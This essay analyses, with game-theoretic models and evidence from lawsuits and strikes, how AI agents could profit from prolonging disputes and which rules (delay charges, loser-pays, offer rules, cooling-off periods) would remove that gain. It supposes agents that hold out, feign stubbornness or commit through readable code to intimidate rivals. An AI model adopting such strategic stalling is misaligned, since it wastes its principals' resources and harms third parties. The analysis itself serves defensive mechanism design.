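# Designing rules that make it unprofitable for AI agents to prolong conflicts

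## How can an agent profit from prolonging a conflict?

AI agents are programs that act for a person or firm with little supervision, doing things like placing orders, haggling over prices and claiming refunds. When two agents claim the same thing, at least one has to give way. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied for half a century why animals, firms and states so often prolong conflicts that harm them, even when they could end them. That work is the main source of ideas for rules that would make delay unprofitable for AI agents. The five kinds of rule discussed most often are charges for delay, mandatory cooling-off periods, caps on escalation, binding arbitration and trusted verifiers. Most of the evidence about them comes from strikes, lawsuits, wars and blockchain dispute systems, since direct tests on AI agents are recent and few.

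### Terms and a running example

A dispute exists when two or more agents, the disputants, have direct claims to the same thing and have not agreed how to divide it. Prolongation means keeping a dispute open, at a cost to others, when an available settlement would leave every disputant better off. A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what agents may do and what each pays or receives as a result. Its designer usually faces a participation constraint, which requires that each agent expect to do at least as well by entering the mechanism as by staying out.

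Prolonging a dispute is different from starting or intensifying one. An agent starts a dispute when it lodges a claim, which it may have every right to do. It intensifies a dispute when it increases the harm per hour, for example by filing a hundred motions where one would do. Prolonging a dispute affects only the number of hours. Total harm is roughly the harm per hour times the number of hours, so a rule can reduce one factor while the other rises. An agent can prolong a dispute in good faith, as when it has a sincere claim but turns down a split that is better for both sides. If both sides are still gathering evidence and no mutually better settlement exists yet, neither is prolonging the dispute, however long it takes.

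Suppose two purchasing agents, A and B, each claim the whole of an escrow, which is money that a neutral custodian holds until the claimants agree. The escrow contains V = 100, and A and B could split it in the first minute and take 50 each. Keeping its claim alive costs each agent c = 1 per hour, in computing time and in orders it cannot fund. A competitor with no claim on the escrow picks up those orders and earns g = 3 per hour for as long as the deadlock lasts. This competitor is an outside beneficiary, an agent that gains while a dispute lasts but is not a party to it.

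### Outlasting a rival

If A and B do not split the prize, they are in a war of attrition, a contest in which each side uses up resources to stay in and the last to quit takes the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to describe animals that compete for territory by waiting (Helgesson and Wennberg, 2012, *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players*). Economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining.

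How long will A wait? Suppose B gives up at a steady rate h, so that in a short stretch of time dt it quits with probability h·dt. By waiting through that stretch A pays c·dt and wins V with probability h·dt. A is equally willing to stay and to leave only if the two balance:

c·dt = h·V·dt, hence h = c/V.

With the numbers above, B concedes at a rate of 0.01 per hour, about a 1 per cent chance in each hour. By the same argument, A concedes at the same rate. Neither side can then do better by changing its plan, so this is an equilibrium. Game theorists call it mixed because each side leaves its quitting time to chance. *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information*, a set of lecture-style notes, derives the general rule for costs and prizes that change over time: the cost of staying a moment longer equals the value of winning times the rate at which the opponent exits.

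The probability that both agents are still in after t hours is exp(−2ct/V). Integrating this over all t gives an expected length of V/(2c) = 50 hours. Together A and B pay 2c per hour, so on average they spend 2c × V/(2c) = V = 100, the full value of the prize.

On average, neither agent profits, because each wins the 100 half the time and pays 50 in expectation whether it wins or loses. Holding out is still tempting because the winner of a single dispute comes out ahead if it ends within 100 hours, which happens about 86 per cent of the time. Past spending doesn't reduce the temptation. At hour 80, A can't recover the 80 it has spent, and one more hour still costs 1 and carries a 1 per cent chance of winning 100. The whole contest counts as prolongation under the definition above, because the 50–50 split would have left both agents better off at hour zero, and a fresh split would still do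 so at hour 80.

There are other equilibria, and in some of them delay, or the prospect of it, pays very well. If B is sure that A will stay past hour 100, then waiting A out costs more than the prize is worth and B does best to quit at once. A's plan to stay costs it nothing, since B never puts it to the test. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out the full set of equilibria and found, in games like this one with no end date, a continuous family. One side, and only one, may concede at the very start with some probability; if it does not, both sides go on conceding at the steady rates derived above. In the escrow example the family looks like this:

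| Chance that B concedes at once | Expected length | Expected cost to the pair | A's expected gain | Third agent's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 hours | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| 50% | 25 hours | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 100% | 0 hours | 0 | 100 | 0 |

B's expected payoff is zero in every row. Whether the contest is worth nothing or 100 to A depends on how long B believes A can hold out, so an agent can gain a great deal by appearing unwilling to give in.

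The 50-hour figure is best read as a benchmark for disputants that are alike and know it. *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2022) shows that the mixed equilibrium is fragile. If payoffs during the contest fluctuate at random and the two sides receive different amounts on leaving, only equilibria without randomisation survive in the paper's model, however small the fluctuation or the difference. But *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) constructs an equilibrium in which two unequal firms do wear each other down, though the chances of exit are concentrated at particular market conditions instead of being spread evenly. Two copies of the same AI model, running the same software at the same price, come closer to being alike and knowing it than most pairs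 of firms do.

### Signalling under private information

The baseline assumes that A and B know each other's costs. Usually they do not, which creates a second way to gain from delay. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting destroys value that they could have shared. In his example, two players can divide $100 or fight a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. War is worth $30 to each, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both. But if each side is certain that it would win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

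Fearon argued that a lack of information cannot fully explain conflict, since both sides would gain by sharing what they know. They fail to do so because each has private information (what it knows about its own strength, costs or patience and the others do not) and a reason to lie about it. If B announces that staying in the dispute costs it almost nothing, A learns nothing, because B would say the same if its costs were high. A can learn only from an action that a weaker agent would not want to copy, such as staying in the dispute for another ten hours, which costs an agent with high running costs far more than one with low ones.

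Sometimes an agent that wants to prove its strength cannot. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Part of this gap came from Japan's better knowledge of both armies. Fearon argues that Japan could not close the gap because the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

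Fearon wrote about how wars begin, but the parties face the same obstacle to a deal at every later point in the conflict. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) models how it plays out over time. In the model, several players want a public good and each hopes that somebody else will pay for it. Some are "stubborn", meaning that they value the good too little ever to pay. As others give in, a player who is still waiting looks increasingly likely to be stubborn. Li also found that if the others think a player probably values the good highly, they wait longer and that player ends up paying sooner. An agent in such a contest therefore has a strong reason to hide how much it wants the conflict to end.

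Reputation gives an agent more to gain from prolonging a conflict. Fearon notes that a state may fight a war it expects to lose in order to deter later challengers. A purchasing agent with a thousand suppliers has the same motive, and the 100 in escrow may be the smallest factor in its decision.

### Living off the status quo

Some disputants benefit while a dispute stays open. If A collects interest of 0.4 per hour on the escrow while the claim is open, its net cost falls to 0.6 per hour, and it will now stay in as long as there is at least a 0.6 per cent chance each hour that B quits. If the interest is above 1 per hour, A profits from waiting even if B will never quit, and B can only give up or pay A to settle. The economists Alesina and Drazen, whose 1991 model Li cites, described delayed budget reform in a similar way. Interest groups put off stabilising an economy because the group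 that gives in first carries the larger share of the burden, and each group knows privately how well it can tolerate the disorder.

Holding out counts as prolongation only while A gains less per hour than B loses, because some payment from B to A would then leave both better off. If A gains more than B loses, no such payment exists. The dispute may still be a nuisance to everyone else, but ending it means making A worse off or paying A with outside money.

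In the mixed equilibrium for the unequal case, B now concedes at a rate of 0.006 per hour while A still concedes at 0.01. The dispute lasts 62.5 hours on average, and A wins only 37.5 per cent of the time, which is odd because A earns income from delay. Real disputants seem unlikely to behave this way. An equilibrium in which B recognises A's advantage and quits at once seems more likely, and A then gets the whole escrow because of its income from delay.

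### Settlements that nobody can enforce

Two agents may agree on every fact and still not settle, because one of them expects the other to break the deal. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and his central case is a rival that is growing stronger. Say that A would win a fight with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability p₂ from the next period on. After that, A will demand more, and no promise it makes now can stop it. With δ for the weight that B puts on the next period relative to the present one, and c_B for B's cost of fighting, B fights today whenever

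δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

If p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and a fight costs B as much as one period's full control of the prize, fighting now is worth 4 to B. A's best peace offer, which gives B everything today and takes most of it back later, is worth 1.9. B fights because it fears the settlement it will have to accept once A is stronger, even though neither side is misinformed or malicious.

In the escrow example, suppose A's budget will triple next month and nothing stops A from reopening a settled claim. B then has good reason to refuse a split today that it would accept if a court or contract could make the split final.

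Fearon considered a third obstacle, prizes that cannot be divided, but thought it weaker because side payments or a lottery can usually create a middle ground. Money in escrow is especially easy to divide. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, likewise treats private information and weak commitment as the most plausible reasons for rational agents to fight. It gives an example of what could happen without those two obstacles. Two countries that trust the same war simulator could run it once to decide who gets a disputed territory, with the same odds as a real war and none of the damage.

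Better bargaining skill would not necessarily get agents that far. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which also published Clifton's agenda, points out that capable agents can have incompatible standards of fairness and may refuse on principle any offer below their own standard, to avoid being exploited. If A paid in 70 of the 100 and thinks refunds should match contributions, while B thinks the shares should be equal, they agree on who gets 80 and fight over the other 20. By the baseline formula, that fight lasts 10 hours and costs the pair 20. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to refuse, because losing one round may be worth it if the other side then adopts their standard in all later rounds.

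### Gains to an outsider

The third agent pays nothing, risks nothing and collects 3 per hour. Over a dispute of average length, that comes to 150, which is more than the escrow. Its hourly income also exceeds the 2 per hour that the dispute costs A and B together, so it could pay both of them to continue and still make a profit.

Fearon opens his article with a similar case, in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. He calls such mechanisms "very important empirically" but sets them aside because his subject is states that act as one. The split between who decides and who bears the losses deserves more attention for AI agents. A vendor that runs A and bills A's owner by the hour is an outside beneficiary that also controls one of the disputants.

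### What changes when the disputants are software

In this model, lower running costs prolong the conflict without changing the two agents' expected combined cost. If c falls from 1 to 0.01 per hour for both agents, the expected length rises from 50 hours to 5,000, or about seven months. The expected cost to the pair is still 100, because V/(2c) hours at 2c per hour always comes to V. The third agent's expected income rises from 150 to 15,000, and everyone else who suffers or benefits from the open dispute can expect to do so for a hundred times as long.

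AI agents also don't get tired. The equilibrium requires an agent to be exactly as willing to continue at hour 200 as it was in the first hour. A program can follow that rule exactly, while people get tired, run out of patience or are told to stop spending.

Copying agents affects how many claimants there are as well as how similar they are. Helgesson and Wennberg study one many-player version in which players drop out one at a time and each collects a slightly larger prize than the one before. With a very large crowd, prizes that rise smoothly from 0 to 100 and a cost of 1 per hour, the contest lasts 100 hours, twice as long as with two players. Li found that in a large population with equal costs, waiting destroys a fixed share of the public good's value, equal to the cost of providing it divided by the highest value that any player could have. If ending a deadlock costs the volunteer 20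 and the highest possible value is 100, everyone loses a fifth of the benefit to delay. Both results assume that the players decide separately. Sybil identities break this assumption because they are many apparent participants run by one actor, who can choose which of them gives way and when.

Two AI agents can exchange thousands of offers in an hour and search the possible splits far more thoroughly than human negotiators, which should help them settle. But speed does little to remove their reasons for refusing a good split once they have found it. A dispute that runs for 50 hours over a weekend may also end, with the money spent, before either owner looks at it.

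The largest difference between human and AI negotiators may be their ability to commit. A human negotiator who swears never to give in can always change their mind, and the other side knows it. If a rival can read an agent's code and the agent's owner cannot change it in time, the agent could show that it will not quit before hour 101. B's best reply is then to concede immediately. But B's designer can use the same strategy. If both agents have fixed instructions to stay for at least 150 hours, neither can stop early, and together they spend at least 300 on a prize of 100. Readable code could also make a settlement believable, which would remove the commitment problem described above. These conclusions are deduced from theory, and experiments are needed to test whether current AI agents behave this way.

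### What a countermeasure has to achieve

A rule against prolonging conflicts must first remove the gain from delay, and that is easy to get wrong. Suppose the custodian tries to limit a dispute by announcing that it will pay each side 50 at hour 30 if they have not agreed by then. Each agent can now expect 50 minus 30 hours of costs, a net 20, by waiting, and nothing by conceding. Under the conditions that Hendricks and colleagues give, both agents waiting until hour 30 becomes an equilibrium, so the rule can make the dispute last the full 30 hours.

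The agents must also be willing to accept the rule, and this participation constraint depends on what each expects to get without it. An agent that foresees the symmetric war of attrition expects zero, so it should accept almost any rule. One that expects its rival to give up immediately expects 100 and will refuse any rule that offers less. An agent that profits from the status quo will want compensation for the income it would lose. The agents whose behaviour most needs to change are therefore the hardest to persuade to accept the rule voluntarily.

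Finally, the rule has to withstand coalitions, which are groups of agents that coordinate their moves or share the proceeds. A charge that makes delay unprofitable for A alone may still leave it profitable for A and the third agent together, because 3 per hour can offset a sizeable loss to A. If the two can make side payments, which are transfers the mechanism does not control, the designer has to consider their joint gain from delay as well as A's own gain.

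## Do charges for delay shorten disputes?

The most direct way to remove the gain from delay is to impose a delay charge, which disputants pay and which grows with the length of the dispute. Whether the charge shortens the dispute depends largely on who receives the money.

Suppose the escrow custodian charges A and B f = 2 per hour each, on top of the c = 1 per hour that each already spends. The figures below are worked examples calculated from the war of attrition in the previous section, not published findings. They assume that A and B are alike and that neither expects the other to give up at once.

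### Who receives the money

If the charges go to an outside fund, an hour of waiting costs each agent 3 instead of 1. By the same balance as before, each side now concedes at a rate of (c + f)/V = 0.03 per hour, and the expected length falls from 50 hours to V/(2(c + f)) = 16.7. A and B use about 33 in real resources, a third of the earlier amount, but they also pay 67 in charges, so their combined expected loss is still 100. The gain goes to others. The fund receives 67, and anyone harmed by the open dispute is harmed for a third as long. But the competitor that picks up the lost orders earns 50 instead of 150.

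If A and B pay their charges to each other, the payments cancel. Waiting then costs each side 1 per hour, as it did without the charge, and the dispute again lasts 50 hours on average.

A designer might prefer to make the loser bear both charges, so that an agent with a good claim can expect to pay nothing. An agent that quits at hour t then owes the fund 2ft, and the winner owes it nothing. Staying for another moment dt costs an agent c·dt and adds 2f·dt to the bill it will owe if it eventually loses. If the rival quits in that moment, the agent wins V and also escapes a bill of 2ft. It is equally willing to stay and to leave when

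(c + 2f)·dt = h(t)·(V + 2ft)·dt, hence h(t) = (c + 2f)/(V + 2ft).

The expected length is again V/(2(c + f)) = 16.7 hours, but more disputes are very short or very long. Each side's concession rate starts at 0.05 and drops to 0.01 by hour 100. Half of all disputes end within 8 hours, compared with 11.6 hours when each side pays its own charge, but about 1.8 per cent run past hour 100, compared with 0.25 per cent. A dispute that gets that far can be expected to last another 83 hours, longer than if there had been no charge. By then the quitter owes 400 over a prize of 100, so even a small chance that the rival will quit first keeps each agent in the dispute.

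The two rules give the same average because, in this equilibrium, each agent expects no more from staying than from quitting at hour zero, which would get it nothing. Together the agents win a prize of 100, so an average of 100 must leave the pair. Running costs alone take 2 per hour from the pair, so the dispute lasts an average of 50 hours. Adding the charges raises the total to 6 per hour and shortens the average to 16.7 hours. If the loser pays both charges to the winner, that money stays within the pair and the average returns to 50 hours.

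| Rule | Each side's concession rate | Expected length | Running costs | Paid to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.01 | 50 hours | 100 | 0 |
| Each pays the fund | 0.03 | 16.7 hours | 33 | 67 |
| Each pays the other | 0.01 | 50 hours | 100 | 0 |
| Loser pays both charges to the fund | 0.05, falling to 0.01 by hour 100 | 16.7 hours | 33 | 67 |
| Loser pays both charges to the winner | 0.05, falling to 0.006 by hour 100 | 50 hours | 100 | 0 |

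### Shrinking the prize

In the war of attrition a dispute ends only when one side surrenders. Agents that can propose splits have another way out, and a charge can then work without anyone paying it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who take turns. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. Suppose that waiting a round multiplies the value of the prize by d₁ for player 1 and by d₂ for player 2. Let x be the share player 1 gets when it proposes and y the share player 2 gets when it proposes. Player 2 will accept anything as good as waiting, which is worth d₂y, so player 1 can keep x = 1 − d₂y. By the same reasoning y = 1 − d₁x. Putting the two together gives

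x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only division consistent with rational play at every stage, and the players agree on it in the first round. If the escrow loses 1 per cent per round for both sides, the first proposer gets 50.25 per cent and the other gets 49.75 per cent. The first proposer's advantage almost disappears between programs that exchange thousands of offers an hour, because the escrow loses very little between offers.

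Fixed fees give a much harsher result. Rubinstein found that if each player pays a set amount per round, the side with the lower cost takes the whole prize when it proposes first, and all but its own cost for one round when it does not. With a prize of 100 and costs per round of 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, A gets at least 99. If both sides are charged an extra 2 per round, A still has the lower cost and gets at least 97. A designer who cares about the terms of the settlement as well as its speed therefore has a reason to shrink the escrow by a percentage each round instead of charging each side a fixed fee. The money removed must go to neither side, for the reason given above.

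A percentage charge still favours the agent that loses less by waiting, though. If waiting a round costs A 1 per cent of the prize's value and B 5 per cent, perhaps because B needs the money sooner, A gets about 84 per cent of the prize.

Rubinstein's players know each other's costs. When one side has private information, the parties delay agreement even though waiting is expensive. In *The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation*, Spier (1992) modelled pretrial bargaining with private information and found that a fixed cost in every round produces a U-shaped pattern of settlements, with many at the start, few in the middle and many just before the trial. A per-round charge may therefore do least to encourage settlement in the middle of a dispute, when the parties have already paid a good deal.

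Parties with full information can still delay agreement if their conduct during the dispute affects what they earn from it. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* adds to Rubinstein's model a game that determines what the players earn while they disagree. In equilibrium, sufficiently patient players may put off agreement, and the length of the delay depends on what they can earn in that game, not on how quickly they discount the future. If an agent profits from the status quo, taking away its income during the dispute therefore changes the payoffs that sustain the delay, while reducing the value of the future prize may change nothing.

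Human bargainers also depart from the formula. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, shaped the outcome. The model fitted the data best when it allowed for a bias towards refusing inequitable offers. B might well turn down 16 out of 100, and an AI agent trained on human negotiations, or instructed by an owner with a sense of fairness, might do the same. These bargaining experiments do not measure how strong that tendency is in AI agents.

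### Making the loser pay legal fees

Most of the practical evidence on such charges comes from lawsuits. Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers whatever the result. Under the English (or British) rule, the loser also pays all or much of the winner's bill, which resembles the case above in which the loser pays both charges.

*Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2000) models a trial as an auction. Two litigants have equally good claims, and each privately knows what the disputed asset is worth to them. Each chooses how much to spend on lawyers, and the court gives the asset to whoever presents the better case, which the model assumes is whoever spent more. In the model, expected spending per trial is highest under the British rule, where the loser repays the winner's costs, lower where the loser repays only a fraction of them, and lower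 still under the American rule, where each side pays its own.

Their formulas give the size of the effect. Let β be the share of its own bill that the winner still has to pay. If the asset is worth between 0 and 100 to each litigant, with every value equally likely, total expected spending is 33/β. That is 33 under the American rule (β = 1) and 67 when the loser repays half of the winner's costs. As β approaches zero, the total grows without limit. The model is unrealistic at that end because its litigants have unlimited budgets and cannot drop out, but the direction of the effect makes sense. A litigant that expects to be repaid if it wins has less reason to economise, and it has more to lose if it doesn't win.

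The same feature also makes going to court less attractive. Baye and colleagues conclude that a rule that lowers spending per trial tends to increase the number of trials, so the total cost to society could rise or fall. They also tested a 1991 proposal by a US government council under Vice President Dan Quayle. The loser would reimburse the winner up to the amount the loser had spent, so each dollar spent on a losing case would cost two. In their model, average spending is the same as under the American rule, because litigants who care little about the asset spend less and those who care a lot spend more.

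Spending in this model measures how hard the parties fight, not how long the dispute lasts. *The Timing of Out-of-Court Settlements Revisited* (Zhou, 2010) reports that a 1996 study by Fournier and Zuehlke found that moving from the American to the English rule delays settlement. Their explanation is that fee-shifting magnifies the effect of private information. If the loser pays everything, a defendant who privately knows it will probably win has even more reason to hold out, and one who will probably lose has more reason to pretend it expects to win.

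### Charging the side that refused a good offer

An offer-of-judgment rule charges a party for refusing a settlement offer instead of for losing. Under Rule 68 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant can make a formal settlement offer. If the plaintiff refuses it and then wins no more than the offer, the plaintiff pays the defendant's court costs from after the offer was made. For example, if the plaintiff refuses $1,000 and the court awards $800, the plaintiff keeps the $800 but owes those costs.

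There is a theoretical case for this approach. Spier (1994), in *Pretrial Bargaining and the Design of Fee-Shifting Rules*, found that the greatest number of disputes settle when the allocation of legal costs depends on how close the court's award comes to what the parties announced before trial, a rule similar to Rule 68. She also found that Rule 68 increases the settlement rate when one side has private information about the size of the damages, but reduces it when the private information is about who will win.

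A plausible reason for the difference is that a plaintiff in a dispute over liability wins either the full amount, which is more than any reasonable offer, or nothing, which is less. Rule 68 then works as a loser-pays rule, with the drawbacks described above. When only the amount is in doubt, the rule penalises a plaintiff who exaggerates it. A rule of this kind should therefore help if A and B disagree about how large a refund should be, but it could make settlement less likely if they disagree about whether the goods arrived.

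In Spier's game, only one side has private information. *Optimal Fee Shifting Rules* finds that when both sides have it, the best fee-shifting rules are "flat" and do not affect the settlement rate. Two AI agents working for different owners would usually both have private information, since each knows its own budget and instructions.

Disputants are also tempted to lower their offers, which puts a settlement at risk, while a neutral mediator proposing a split is not. Lu, Lu and Riis (2026), in *Peace Through Side Payments*, study a player who can pay a rival to stay out of an all-pay auction, a contest in which every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder wins. In their model, peace is possible but never secure, because the player making the offer always has a reason to try a slightly lower one. An offer-of-judgment rule partly counteracts this temptation, since an offer far below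 the eventual award doesn't protect the party that made it.

Experiments with human subjects have found modest effects. According to *Experiments on the Effects of Cost Shifting, Court Costs, and Discovery*, earlier research found that one-way cost-shifting rules, such as Rule 68, promote efficient settlement less well than rules that bind both sides. *Offer-of-Judgment Rules and Civil Litigation* (Baker and Yoon, 2006) cites an experiment by Anderson and Rowe in which Rule 68 lowered the minimum plaintiffs would accept by 7 per cent and the maximum defendants would pay by 14 per cent. If the two figures started close together, the rule favoured defendants and left the two sides further apart.

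Baker and Yoon's study uses real lawsuits. Rule 68 usually puts only trivial court costs at stake, and lawyers on both sides had reported that the rule made little difference to them. New Jersey had a similar rule that let either side make an offer, but it capped the legal fees one side could owe the other at $750. In September 1994 the state removed the cap. A plaintiff who refused an offer and won less than 80 per cent of it now had to pay all of the defendant's reasonable legal fees from the refusal onwards. A defendant who refused an offer and was ordered to pay more than 120 per cent of it also had to pay the plaintiff's fees, plus 8 per cent interest.

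Baker and Yoon compared 41,545 suits that one large insurer defended in New Jersey and five nearby states between 1992 and 1997. New Jersey suits became 2.3 months shorter relative to those in the other states, or about 7 per cent of the 34-month average. The insurer's legal fees fell by about $1,170 per suit, or 20 per cent, while the damages it paid did not change significantly. This is the best evidence that a substantial charge for refusing a good offer can shorten disputes without changing the damages paid.

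The effect is smaller than it first appears. The regression estimates imply that New Jersey suits became only about 1.1 months shorter, because half of the relative change came from suits elsewhere getting longer. If something other than the fee rule slowed suits in the other states but not in New Jersey, the true effect is smaller still. The data also come from only one side, an insurer with thousands of cases, and do not show what plaintiffs spent.

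An offer rule needs a court or an arbitrator to make the award that the offer is compared with. A and B could use an offer rule only if someone had the authority to divide the escrow for them.

### Interest on late awards

Many courts add interest to an award for the time between the injury and the judgment. The usual argument is that a defendant earns a return on money it owes until it pays, so taking that return away removes a reason to stall. The same argument applies to taking interest income away from an agent that benefits from the status quo.

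The evidence suggests that charging interest on awards lengthens disputes. Zhou studied 54,760 injury claims that insurers in Texas paid between August 2003 and 2008, and found that claims settled more slowly when interest rates on awards were higher. He also cites a 1996 study by Kessler, who found that car accident claims took longer to settle after such interest was introduced. Zhou's explanation builds on Spier's model of bargaining before trial, in which the defendant knows how likely it is to lose and the plaintiff doesn't. Suppose the damages are 100 and the defendant's chance of losing is either 30 or 70 per cent. The plaintiff can expect to win 30 from one type of defendant and 70 from the other, a gap of 40. Two years of interest at 10 per cent raise the award to 121 and the gap to about 48, so the plaintiff has more to gain from holding out to discover which type it faces. In the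 model, a cost that both sides pay for every extra month has the opposite effect, because it makes holding out more expensive without raising the award.

The answer is similar in the escrow example, but the reason is different. Suppose the escrow earns 0.4 per hour and the custodian adds this to the prize. Neither agent receives the interest while the dispute is open, but the winner gets more the longer the dispute lasts. The expected length rises from 50 hours to 62.5, as it did when A collected the interest. If the interest goes to the outside fund, the length returns to 50 hours.

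Zhou's result needs some caution. His data include only claims that ended in a payment of at least $25,000. The interest rate was also the same throughout Texas at any one time and followed the Federal Reserve's prime rate, with a floor of 5 per cent, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of market interest rates. When market rates rise, a defendant also earns more by holding on to its money. But the finding agrees with Kessler's and has a clear mechanism, so a designer should not assume that interest payable to the winner will shorten disputes.

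### Rich agents and weak claimants

A rich agent can pay any of these charges and keep delaying. If A earns 4 per hour from the status quo and has a running cost of 1, a charge of 2 still leaves it with a profit of 1 per hour. An agent that holds out to protect its reputation may also find the charge worth paying. One answer is to base the charge on what an agent gains from the delay. This works where the gain is visible, as with interest on an account that the custodian controls. It is much harder when the gain is a reputation, or a payment from somebody outside the dispute.

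Another answer is to charge richer agents more per hour, but an owner could get round this by sending an agent that appears to have very little money. The theory doesn't clearly support it either. If A pays 5 per hour and B pays 1, B concedes three times as fast as A in the mixed equilibrium, the same odd reversal that appeared when A earned interest on the escrow. In practice B might hold out because A's costs are higher, but the designer can't count on that.

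A more serious objection is that charges may force a weaker party with a just claim to give up. Suppose B can spend only 30. Without a charge it can stay in for 30 hours, which may be long enough for its owner to come back after a weekend and look at the file. With an added charge of 2 per hour, it has to leave after 10. Charges also make intimidation easier. When each side pays its own charge, A only has to threaten to stay for 33 hours, rather than 100, to make B quit at once. Baye and colleagues raise a similar concern about moving the United States towards the British rule, which they say could turn the courts into a playing field for the wealthy.

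Making the loser pay both charges helps against intimidation. B owes nothing to the fund if it outlasts A, so A still has to threaten 100 hours. But B must be confident of winning and able to pay both charges if it loses, and a poor agent is less likely to be able to pay. An offer-based rule seems better suited to this problem, because a claimant can avoid the charge by making or accepting a reasonable offer early, however little money it has.

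Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, suggest another way to limit intimidation. In one version of their model, each side pays a small preparation cost that rises with the longest time it is prepared to stay, and pays it even if the rival quits early. However small this cost is, the game then has one equilibrium instead of many, and as the cost shrinks, that equilibrium approaches the one in which both sides wear each other down. A custodian could reproduce this by making agents buy their hours in advance, without refunds. If the two agents were alike, A would no longer gain from merely appearing stubborn. But a dispute in which B would have quit immediately would now last about 50 hours on average.

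Betto and Thomas show that giving the weaker side a discount can backfire when competing reduces the prize's value. In one of their examples, a player is better off with higher costs, because its cost structure makes very high bids relatively cheap, and those bids destroy so much of the prize's value to the rival that the rival competes less. Lowering that player's costs would remove the advantage. The result requires a prize that loses value as the opponent's effort rises, so it applies more to melting escrows than to ordinary hourly fees.

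A designer should also avoid charging for the work of settling. Anderlini, Felli and Immordino (2019), in *Costly Pretrial Agreements*, note that the parties have to spend something before they can negotiate. If the side that bears most of this expense has little bargaining power, it may refuse to pay, and the two may never settle even though both know that litigation is wasteful. For example, if B must spend 5 to prepare a proposal and expects A to leave it a gain of only 3, B will not prepare one. A charge that keeps running during negotiation adds to this expense, but pausing it lets A stall for free. The custodian can avoid both problems by paying for B's preparation out of the fund, as long as it can tell a real proposal from a sham.

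### Who collects the charge

Paying the charges to a third party shortens the dispute, but the third party then profits from delay. In the escrow example, the fund receives 4 for every hour that A and B stay in the dispute. Raising the charge doesn't solve this, because the fund's expected income per dispute, V·f/(c + f), rises from 67 when f is 2 to 91 when f is 10. A custodian that keeps the charges therefore gains from high charges, more disputes and any procedural step that adds an hour.

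Gong and McAfee's *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules* found that lawyers always benefit from the English rule, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, because it raises the stakes and litigants buy more legal services. An AI vendor that bills by the hour also benefits when its customers use more of its services.

The collector should therefore have no influence over how long the dispute lasts. The custodian could destroy the money or give it to a body that has no say in the proceedings. Baker and Yoon mention Chung's 1996 argument that Rule 68 would be more efficient if a plaintiff who failed to beat an offer paid the defendant's later costs to a third party instead of the defendant. The custodian could also return the money to all its users as lower fees, provided that A's and B's shares are too small to affect their decisions. If a platform has only a handful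 of users, most of the money would go back to the agents that paid it, and the charge would lose much of its effect.

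## Do mandatory cooling-off periods work, and would they work on AI agents?

A delay charge makes each hour of a dispute more expensive, while a cooling-off period bars the parties from taking some step, such as striking or finalising a divorce, until a set time has passed. The pause takes time, so it can shorten a dispute only if the parties come out of it more willing to settle.

The parties may be more willing to settle after a cooling-off period because their anger has faded. New evidence may also have arrived, such as a carrier's record showing that the goods were delivered, or somebody with authority over the negotiators, such as an AI agent's owner, may have had time to step in.

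But a pause gives each side time to raise money and find allies. In the escrow example, the outside competitor earns 72 during a 24-hour pause and can spend some of that to keep A in the dispute. If A is getting stronger, B has a reason to fight before the pause starts, just as a state may attack a rising rival early. A pause also benefits whoever prefers the status quo.

### Strikes in Canada

Many Canadian provinces forbid strikes for a period after conciliation, in which a government official tries to help the two sides agree. These waiting periods have ranged from 2 to 21 days. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) uses differences between provinces, and changes within them, to estimate the rules' effects. The data cover 4,340 private-sector negotiations between 1967 and 1993, each involving at least 500 workers. About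 16 per cent led to a strike, and the average strike lasted 59 days.

In their theory, a union that can't strike can still apply pressure by continuing to work under the expired contract. This hurts the employer less per day than a strike does. They therefore expected a ten-day pause to shorten later strikes by less than ten days, which implies that disputes outlasting the pause take longer overall.

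The table gives their estimates for each ten days of cooling-off. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike | down about 1 percentage point | down 9 to up 8 points |
| Length of large strikes | down about 20% | down 65% to up 80% |
| Length of strikes of all sizes | none | down 15% to up 17% |
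| Pay after inflation | down about 4% | down 7% to down 1% |

The first two estimates are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The data are consistent with a fall of 9 points, which would cut the number of strikes by more than half. The estimate for strikes of all sizes, based on 12,929 strikes, is more informative and shows no effect.

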